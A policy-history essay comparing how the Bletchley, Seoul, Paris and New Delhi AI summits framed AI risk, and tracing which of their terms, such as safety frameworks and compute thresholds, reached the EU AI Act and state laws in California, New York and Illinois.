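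It is hard to tell who got the wider wording into the declaration. Several of the harms it names match those raised at the British consultation events, but this is only weak evidence that the events influenced the text, which Collier would call a "straw in the wind". The terms "human-centric" and "trustworthy", which also appear in the declaration, were already familiar from the European guidelines and the OECD principles, and any of the 28 governments could have asked for them. Publishing the negotiating drafts would settle the question.

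### What the roundtables agreed on

On 1 November, eight groups of officials, company representatives, academics and campaigners discussed different aspects of AI risk. Their chairs' conclusions appear in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The group on misuse agreed that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less skilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, and it expected the danger to grow. Another group thought companies needed better safety policies within months, and that governments would still have to set standards and regulate.

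Participants disagreed more about what to do:

- On open models, which anyone can download, they recognised benefits for research and transparency. But a developer cannot withdraw such a model after discovering that it is dangerous, and the group on unexpected capabilities asked for more discussion of how to balance the two.
- On loss of control, they thought current systems were fairly easy to manage, because these needed human prompting, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the physical world. Nobody knew whether developers could ever build a system that escaped human oversight, and there was too little evidence to rule it out.
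- On a pause, the same group said only that one "may" be suitable for some aspects of frontier development. It would depend on whether governments could stop people from evading it.
- On how far companies should increase their models' capabilities, or whether anyone could prevent this, the debate continued.

Two groups also used "existential" for different dangers. The group on loss of control used it in the usual sense of a threat to humanity, and concluded that current models posed no such risk. The group on AI in society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, concluded that frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

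Some of the scientists' boldest proposals have no counterpart in the declaration. The group wanted off switches that nobody could remove and thought companies should have to prove their models safe. In the declaration, developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and governments only encourage them to be open about their plans.

The roundtables could hardly have shaped the declaration, though, because the countries agreed to it on the day the groups met. Experts who influenced the text must have done so beforehand, for example through the discussion paper or by advising a delegation. So the claim that the Bletchley discussions produced the declaration's definition of AI risk fails a hoop test, like the claim that Toronto produced the IPCC.

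On the second day, a smaller group discussed government testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. China and India had signed the declaration but are not on the list.

### Seoul and Paris

The same ten governments and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later. It called for new or larger safety institutes and an international network to connect them. Sixteen AI companies also made voluntary safety commitments. The declaration's full title, as Singh and colleagues give it, refers to "safe, innovative and inclusive AI", so safety was now one of three aims in the title. References to safety hardly fell in number, perhaps because the UK co-hosted the summit.

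France hosted the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. The final statement, on "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", has much less about extreme dangers than the two earlier declarations. The United States and the UK both refused to sign it, for nearly opposite reasons.

The American vice president, J. D. Vance, used his speech to complain about "hand-wringing about safety" and European regulation, and he wanted governments to discuss AI's opportunities. The British government objected that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not do enough about national security. Commentators who count both refusals as a rejection of AI safety overlook that the American government thought there was too much focus on risk at the summits, while the British government thought the statement dealt too lightly with a particular risk.

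A year later, the UK and the United States both signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about security threats and governance, so the British objections of 2025 would apply to it at least as well. The UK's published reasons do not show whether it changed its mind or had been unwilling to sign without the United States in Paris.

### A development summit

India invited the public as well as officials. About 600,000 people came, according to Singh and colleagues, though Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts the number at 300,000 and describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". India wanted to discuss how people could use AI for farming, health, education and public services, particularly in countries that do not build the leading models.

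The declaration, as published in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), still defines a problem, which is that some countries cannot afford the computers, connections and training needed to use AI and so may miss its benefits. Its remedies are cheaper access, shared examples of successful projects, and help with skills. The people at risk are mostly those who might not get access to a powerful model, whereas in the Bletchley declaration they are those whom such a model might harm.

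Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked this change. She told Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, that it made happiness and welfare credible subjects for such a meeting. But the new framing has gaps too. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, points out that the signatories avoided addressing the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few countries and companies. The United States and China together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and it is difficult to explain why others lack access without mentioning this concentration.

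Safety was still part of the preparations. One of the summit's working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and it proposed a shared collection of testing tools called the AI Safety Commons. In the declaration, the corresponding section is about "Secure and Trusted AI", and the collection is called the Trusted AI Commons. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated to EU member states on 10 February, contains a revised draft that already uses the new names and is otherwise almost identical to the final text. The change was therefore made at least six days before the summit opened. Earlier drafts might show which government asked for it.

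As had happened at Bletchley Park, the participants' discussions probably came too late to affect the wording, given the date of the draft. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome.

The number of signatories depends on the date of the count. On 21 February 2026, Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) gave 86 countries and two international organisations. That evening, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, gave the same total of 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations by 24 February, according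 to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The embassy's undated list has 87 countries, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Singh and colleagues later give 92, which refers to countries in one essay but includes organisations in another.

### Why the United States signed

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he welcomed the summits' move from safety to action to impact, but suspected the new names were little more than "cosmetic". He thought many international forums still had an "atmosphere of fear", and that policies focused on speculative risks protected established companies and shut out developing countries.

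His government endorsed the declaration anyway, and the text helps explain why. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. The signatories promise to respect national sovereignty, and they mostly "take note of" new platforms and principles, which commits them to very little. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept non-binding cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

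The United States also had a commercial interest in a declaration about spreading AI more widely, because it wanted to export the technology. Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology available, and offered American chips, models and finance to countries that wanted it. India and the United States could both sign a text about access, even though India wanted poorer countries to have more control over AI and the United States wanted them as customers.

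### What "frontier" meant by 2026

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments kept the British term "frontier AI". Thirteen companies signed them, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. They agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so that governments could study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to improve how they test their models in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists three more Indian participants, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

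Perrigo found no overt mention in these commitments of the earlier summits' efforts to address AI risks. At Bletchley Park, governments had used "frontier" for the models they thought most dangerous. The term was still used in New Delhi, but it meant little more than that a company built advanced models.

The commitments could still help with safety. If companies test a model for dangerous advice in Hindi or Swahili, they may find that it gives advice it would refuse to give in English. Usage data could show which jobs are disappearing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all". He hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments.

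### Experts or hosts?

If expert evidence had determined the framing, the later declarations should have contained more about danger. In 2023 the group on loss of control was somewhat reassured that AI systems could not plan well or do much on their own. By February 2026 company executives were in New Delhi promoting AI tools that write software and do office work. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that early forms of superintelligence might be "only a couple of years away". A new edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the UK had commissioned after Bletchley Park, covered the risks of such autonomous systems.

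The experts had access to both summits. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the report, and Russell attended both, and Bengio presented the report in New Delhi. The summits received similar advice from some of the same people but produced very different declarations, which is fairly good evidence that the advice did not decide the framing.

A change in membership cannot explain much either. According to the embassy's list, all but two of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley Park, Nigeria and Türkiye, also endorsed the New Delhi text. India itself had signed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm. Most of these governments seem to have been willing to accept whichever account of the problem the host proposed, as long as it required little of them.

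The change of government in Washington in January 2025 is a better rival explanation. It probably made a text about safety harder to agree on in New Delhi, and it might account for the disappearance of the word "safety". But it does not explain the Paris statement well, because the French hosts had already moved away from extreme risks and the United States still refused to sign. Brookings offers another reason for the shift, that much of the world wants to use AI and fears being left out. India organized its summit around this existing concern.

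All four texts are consistent with their hosts' priorities. The UK hosted or co-hosted the two summits whose texts covered safety most, and India hosted or co-chaired the two whose texts covered it least. But four cases are very few, and other conditions changed along with the hosts. The UK government might also have wanted a different kind of summit if it had hosted again in 2026.

Experts mattered most before a host had fixed its agenda. In 2023 they gave the British government a name for the category, a list of dangers and a reason to hold the meeting. Researchers who had studied bias for years could have supplied a different agenda, but the government did not build its summit around them. India likewise found people who had worked on language and access. Each host chose which kind of expertise would define the problem, which fits Jasanoff's point about sponsors.

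### The institutes and their new names

The early summits' most lasting result is a set of government offices that test AI models. The UK and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Singapore and the EU, among others, followed. At Seoul, governments agreed to connect these offices in a network.

Singh and colleagues call this spread the "Bletchley effect". It is doubtful that the summit led to the UK's own institute, since the government was already describing the institute's work on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, and the Frontier AI Taskforce had been recruiting researchers for months. The summit may have given ministers a deadline. It is a more plausible cause of the later institutes and the network, since other governments had no obvious plans for them in early 2023.

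In 2025, days after the Paris summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues describe the institutes as having broadened beyond earlier concerns about bias and freedom of speech to include national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the British institute's focus seems to have narrowed, since the government had said in October 2023 that the institute would examine everything from bias and disinformation to cyber and biological threats, which already included security.

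The new names therefore fit part of the original frontier framing quite well. Staff who in 2024 tested whether a model could help with a cyberattack could continue that work under the heading of security, but staff who studied discrimination would have found it harder to justify their work. Brookings reported in March 2026 that the American centre still convened the international network. At New Delhi, the American government gave the centre a new job, writing standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

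Haas's observation that organisations rarely reconsider past choices helps explain why the institutes lasted. Closing an institute is harder than dropping a word from a declaration, because the government has to dismiss specialists, end agreements with companies, and give up its own means of checking what the companies say. Renaming the institute is easier, and it lets a new minister claim to have changed direction.

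### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates in July 2026 at the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to lead the preparations. It estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda.

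The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, says in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that the organisers will build on all four earlier summits.

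The host is thus using the word "safe" again, but now for the use of AI rather than its development. The British hosts wanted safe development, which concerns what companies build and test before release. Safe use can also mean that hospitals, employers and the public should take more care with whatever the companies release. Gerhard Andrey, a Swiss member of parliament, wrote in *Parldigi direkt* that he wants the summit to produce more than a nice group photograph (Andrey, 2026). To judge whether it has, one would need to see which of these meanings the signatories adopt and whether they ask anything of the companies that build the models.

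## Which summit definitions reached binding AI law?

Neither the summit declarations nor the promises companies made at the summits are legally binding. But legislators in Europe and the United States have since passed laws about the same dangers, with some similar wording. The preamble of the EU's AI Act contains a phrase from the Bletchley declaration. California now imposes a duty on large developers that resembles the companies' promise at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The thresholds in these laws for who must comply and how much harm counts as catastrophic do not appear to come from any summit.

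Of the summit definitions, the safety framework can be traced through the most documents. It is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A company might say that it will test whether each new model can help a novice make a pathogen, and that if a model can, it will not release it until it has added filters and better protection against theft.

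### One duty in seven texts

| Text | Date | Key words | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards | None |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | A written "safety and security protocol" | None (vetoed) |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" | None |
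| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | A "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a "frontier AI framework" | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Large developers must publish a safety framework | Binding from January 2027 |
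| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | A similar duty, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Binding from January 2027 |

SB 1047 is older than the Seoul commitments, so it is only partly right to read this table as showing that companies invented the framework, Seoul made it international and legislators then made it compulsory.

### From a few companies to sixteen

Anthropic published its safety policy six weeks before the Bletchley summit, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind four days before the Seoul summit opened. According to Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, each company names capability levels that trigger stricter safeguards and commits to halting or withholding a model if the safeguards are missing. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies in time for Bletchley, so that summit may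 have encouraged the practice.

At Seoul sixteen companies signed up, among them Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Much of the text they signed was old. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI laws and policies, includes a paragraph of "current best practices" that closely follows the commitments seven American companies had made at the White House in July 2023. Both texts, for example, promise "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.)

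The new part was the framework, in which each company would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" and explain how it had chosen them. Each company would publish its framework before the next summit, in France. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

The deadline makes it possible to check whether this had any effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. None of these companies had a comparable document before Seoul, and it is hard to see why else they would have finished within the same few weeks. The EU was also drafting a code that would ask for such frameworks, which may have added to the pressure. Some signatories missed the deadline, but there is good evidence that Seoul spread the practice beyond the companies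 that started it.

The hosts did not say when the commitments would become compulsory. Computer Weekly asked the British government, and a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### A Californian bill older than Seoul

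State senator Scott Wiener announced SB 1047 in February 2024, on the day the American government launched a consortium to develop AI safety tests. His office said the bill would help write the consortium's best practices into state law. The bill already required developers of the largest models to have a written safety and security protocol, so California could not have got that idea from the Seoul summit, which took place more than three months later.

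SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing risk, the same five words SB 1047 used to define its protocol. The bill adopted the name "framework" in September 2025, in amendments that California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists as concessions to the bill's opponents. That was the Seoul term, but by then the EU and the industry also used it, including Meta in its "Frontier AI Framework".

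Publication is a more promising place to look for Seoul's influence. Four weeks after the summit, the bill would have required developers to give their protocols to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). By September, it would have required them to publish the protocols online with sensitive parts removed (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). The change fits the Seoul promise of public frameworks. But legislators had also removed the proposed division from the bill that summer, and publication was an obvious way to let someone else read the protocols. Without a drafting memo, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

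### The governor's experts

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group. One of them, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill.

The group's influence on SB 53 is unusually well documented. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025 without the framework duty and added the duty in July, weeks after the group's final report. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report "perhaps gave the green light". The committee's analysis of SB 53 describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report. Legislators also named the group in the statute, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California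 SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A more telling match is in SB 53's provision for annual review of its definitions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised legislators who set a threshold to consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can verify it. The provision requires the state's Department of Technology to consider the same three points in the same order. The two lists are unlikely to have been written independently.

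Among the experts, Bommasani and colleagues cite the Seoul commitments as one of several existing policies that favour transparency, alongside the White House commitments, a G7 code of conduct and the AI Act. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, claims that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". It doesn't say which commitments it means, but it names four companies that made them: Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All four had signed both the White House and Seoul texts. Wiener's office probably meant the Seoul text, because it describes promises to establish "robust safety and security protocols", and the 2023 White House text contains no such promise.

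Legislators also gave company practice as a reason for the law. According to the statute's findings, the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but not all of them reported enough. Frameworks were a more established practice in 2025 than in early 2024, partly because of the Seoul summit. The summit likely made the duty easier to pass by getting most large companies to agree to it beforehand. It probably did not create the duty, which would have been in SB 1047 even without the summit.

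### What the companies no longer have to promise

SB 53 is less strict than the Seoul commitments about when a company must withhold a model, but it is legally enforceable. At Seoul the companies promised to hold back any model they could not make safe enough. Under SB 53 they must explain how they set their thresholds and how they decide whether to deploy. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", so a company could lawfully choose a lenient threshold and publish it. But once it publishes a framework, it must comply with it and justify any material change within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, whereas a company that broke its Seoul promise risked only embarrassment.

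Lobbying explains part of the difference from earlier drafts. To meet opponents' objections, legislators

- removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030
- raised the annual revenue at which the full duties begin from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections
- made companies' assessments of models they use internally confidential.

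The experts had recommended outside assessment and discussed wider whistleblower protection, but the official report did not protect these provisions once companies objected. Anthropic supported the bill and, Mengesha notes, had already proposed transparency requirements for developers' safety policies. A company that already publishes such a policy loses little when its competitors have to do the same.

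### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That month, Bommasani and colleagues noted that New York and Illinois were both considering bills that would require companies to publish protocols for the most severe risks and undergo yearly audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as mirroring the New York bill.

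New York in turn borrowed from California. Newsom called his law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, she had agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's text. MultiState (2025) had already suggested a motive: matching laws might be easier to defend if the federal government tried to override them.

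The laws still differ. The RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), while California allows 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. That requirement cannot have come from the Seoul summit, where companies agreed only to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Compulsory audits, however, had been in SB 1047 since June 2024.

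The California, New York and Illinois laws do not count as three separate summit successes, because their drafters were reading one another's bills. If the link between the Seoul summit and California's law is weak, the other two laws do not strengthen it.

### How independent chairs wrote the EU's code

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse, as Meta did, have to show compliance another way.

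The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations registered to take part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, revising each after receiving comments in writing and at meetings. They published the final code that July, two months late.

Several of the thirteen had worked on the summits or went on to work on the Californian text:

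- Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned after Bletchley, chaired the group on technical measures. He also reviewed the draft of the California report.
- Marietje Schaake, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, chaired the group on companies' internal governance.
- Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of Schaake's group and another reviewer in California.
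- Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair for transparency, was a lead writer of the California report. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair with Schaake, was one of its contributors.

This is good evidence that the drafters knew the Seoul commitments, and the AI Act required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account. Signatories to the code must set out in advance which risks they would find unacceptable, and they may not go ahead with a model that poses them. This matches the part of the Seoul commitments that California left out. But the drafters also knew the company policies on which the Seoul text was based, and could have used those directly. The overlap in people is the main reason to think that the Seoul commitments probably influenced the code.

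The disclosure rules differ, which suggests that drafters on both sides made their own choices. Under the code, companies send their full frameworks to the AI Office and publish a summary only where this helps to deal with the risks. Wiener's office pointed to this contrast when it promoted SB 53, whose disclosures are less detailed but public.

### From six risks to four

The first draft of the code listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, companies had to assess only four of these, not automated AI research or discrimination. A second list of risks for companies to consider included risks to fundamental rights, public health and the environment. The final code kept the four compulsory risks and added a procedure that companies must use to look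 for other systemic risks, under which a company may conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

Civil rights groups objected that this made protecting rights optional. The chairs reasoned that the code should concentrate on risks specific to the most capable models. Participants in the British government's consultations had objected to a similar focus before the Bletchley summit.

Another complaint was about access. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, argued that the companies had a structural advantage because they had their own workshops with the chairs. Most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings. The Commission held that the additional workshops were justified because model providers were the code's main addressees, and said that all participants would get the minutes.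 Sharing the minutes addresses the charge of secrecy better than the charge of unequal influence, because reading them is a poor substitute for attending. However, the final code still has the stop rule and outside evaluation, which some companies disliked, so access did not get them everything they wanted.

### A phrase from Bletchley

The code's list goes back to the AI Act, which shows the strongest evidence of a summit's influence of any of these laws. The Bletchley declaration warned of risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human ...". The same fourteen words appear in recital 110 of the AI Act, where they describe risks that "international approaches" have identified. The match is almost certainly not a coincidence. The EU had signed the declaration, and its negotiators agreed on the Act five weeks after Bletchley. The Commission's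 original proposal of 2021 had no rules on systemic risks from general-purpose models.

The rest of the recital mentions weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, bias and discrimination, and threats to privacy. This list follows a different source, a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments published on 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley. The G7 code expands a list in the commitments that the White House agreed with seven companies in July 2023. Most of the EU's list of risks therefore began in that agreement and reached the EU through the G7.

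A recital explains a law and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duties. Bletchley thus supplied part of the official reason for the EU's rules on systemic risk, while the duties came from a negotiation that had been going on for months.

### Three kinds of harm in California

The table compares the remaining parts of the definition. The SB 1047 column shows the bill as it stood in June 2024.

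| | Bletchley and Seoul | EU | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | No figure | 10^25 operations | 10^26, and a cost above $100 million | 10^26 |
| Covered risks | Misuse, loss of control, cyber and biological dangers, disinformation | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes by a model acting alone, comparable harms | Weapons, cyberattacks or crimes by a model acting alone, escape from control |
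| Size of harm | No figure | No figure | Mass casualties, or $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |

California's list of risks in SB 53 resembles Bletchley's, but it more likely came from President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023. The order singled out models that could make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. SB 53 covers roughly the same three risks. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reports that Wiener said SB 1047 drew heavily on the order. The Bletchley declaration cannot have shaped the order, which came out before the delegates met.

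Bletchley did indirectly influence how California justified the list. The International AI Safety Report, which the summit initiated, sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bommasani and colleagues based their own account on it. They noted growing but still incomplete evidence for mass disruption of jobs, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks", and loss of control. SB 53's findings refer to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

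The match is close enough to show where the legislators got their words. They kept two of the scientists' three categories and dropped systemic risks, which include job losses, market concentration in a few companies, and damage to privacy. From the shorter list they dropped the labour market, which the experts had also put outside the scope of their own recommendations. An official who reads only the statute would not learn that the scientists had placed mass job losses in the same class of evidence as biological attacks.

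SB 53 also borrows wording unrelated to the summits from an international body. The law defines an AI model as a system that works "for explicit or implicit objectives", which is the OECD's wording from November 2023.

### Where the computation threshold came from

Legislators need a way to decide which models a law covers before anyone knows what the models can do. Training computation is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) traces the idea of basing scrutiny on computation to research papers from 2023 onwards, including Anderljung's, and describes 10^26 operations as an emerging standard.

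California's compute threshold clearly came from Biden's order, which covered models whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047 and SB 53 use both the figure and the phrase, and the Carnegie Endowment also names the order as the source. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold is still in use.

Neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul summit set a numerical threshold. The companies that made commitments at Seoul could define their thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries also agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The later Paris and New Delhi declarations contain no such thresholds. The claim that the summits produced the computation thresholds is therefore unsupported.

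The choice of compute threshold affects which models a law covers. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. A new model trained with that much compute would face the EU's rules on systemic risk but fall outside SB 53 completely. The Commission can also add models below the EU's threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use them.

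California's experts had advised against using computation alone, because it is a poor guide to how people will use a model and because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. They favored thresholds based on company size even less. Legislators used both. A developer that has passed 10^26 operations must publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents, and one that also earns over $500 million a year must publish a framework. The group's advice is reflected mainly in the annual review, through which the Department of Technology can recommend a better measure. This qualifies the evidence above, because a law can name an expert report as its inspiration and still reject some of its firmest advice.

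### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The summits did not define how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The Bletchley declaration used the word "catastrophic" without defining it, and the companies at Seoul agreed to decide for themselves which risks were intolerable. SB 53 is far more precise. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

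The figures do not come from company policies either. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as its example of a catastrophe, and that dollar figure is at least 200 times California's monetary threshold. SB 1047 had used $500 million and an undefined "mass casualties". New York's bill of June 2025 used 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. These look like successive guesses by American legislators and the groups that sponsored the bills, with no demonstrated source in any expert meeting. Bommasani and colleagues propose no figure, and the committee's analysis of SB 53 gives no reason for choosing 50.

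SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes many serious harms. Suppose a state uses a frontier model to decide who qualifies for medical benefits, and 60 people die over a year after the model wrongly refuses them. The deaths exceed the threshold, but they do not arise from one incident, and the model has not helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. The risk therefore falls outside the definition, and the developer's framework need not mention it.

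### A ban that followed a scandal

Some rules on AI have a much shorter history. In January 2026 users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and of children, which caused an international outcry. The EU was then negotiating the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act meant mostly to simplify and delay existing duties. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not ban "nudification" apps, which generate such images. Parliament and the member states added a ban, and the amendment took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, applied from December 2026.

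The before-and-after comparison is convincing evidence that the scandal caused at least the timing of the ban. People understood what was wrong with the images without a summit to explain it, and campaigners already wanted such a ban. The scandal gave them a bill to attach it to, much as Kingdon would expect.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 listed non-consensual intimate images among the harms with already clear evidence, and described the evidence on biological attacks and loss of control as incomplete. The summit hosts and the drafters of SB 53 nevertheless concentrated on the second group. Their argument was that a government that waits for clear evidence of a biological attack will act too late. As a result, expert meetings were most closely connected to the rules on harms that people had not yet seen. On non-consensual intimate images, the EU went from a proposal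 without a ban to a law with one in eight months.

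## Who is left out when AI risk is defined, and does it change the definition?

Critics blame the guest lists for the early summits' focus on severe harms that nobody has yet seen. They argue that the governments at Bletchley Park would have worried about different things if trade unionists and welfare claimants had been there. Some evidence supports this. Experts who answer a broader question name a broader set of risks, and a 2026 Future of Life Institute meeting without AI companies produced very different principles. But inviting more people makes little difference if officials have already written the text, as they had in New Delhi.

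### Counting the guests

Matt Clifford, who helped plan the Bletchley summit, expected about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. The venue was small and he wanted a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, updated the day before the summit, names 120 governments and organisations besides the host. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gives only totals for the New Delhi summit.

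| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 100 planned | About 600,000 |
| Governments | 27, plus the UK | Delegations from more than 100 countries |
| International bodies | 7 | 20 |
| Companies and industry groups | 40 | No official count |
| Academic and civil society bodies | 46 | No official count |
| Trade unions | None | No official count |

Most of the 600,000 were visitors to an exhibition. The minister in charge put their number at over 500,000 in News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). The exhibition filled more than 70,000 square metres and stayed open to the public for an extra day, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026).

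The programme gives a better idea of who had a say. Apar Gupta, who runs the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed 793 public events before the summit opened. Government bodies had organised about 40 per cent of them, and companies and industry associations another 35 per cent (Gupta (2026), in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*). All other organisers accounted for the remaining 200 or so.

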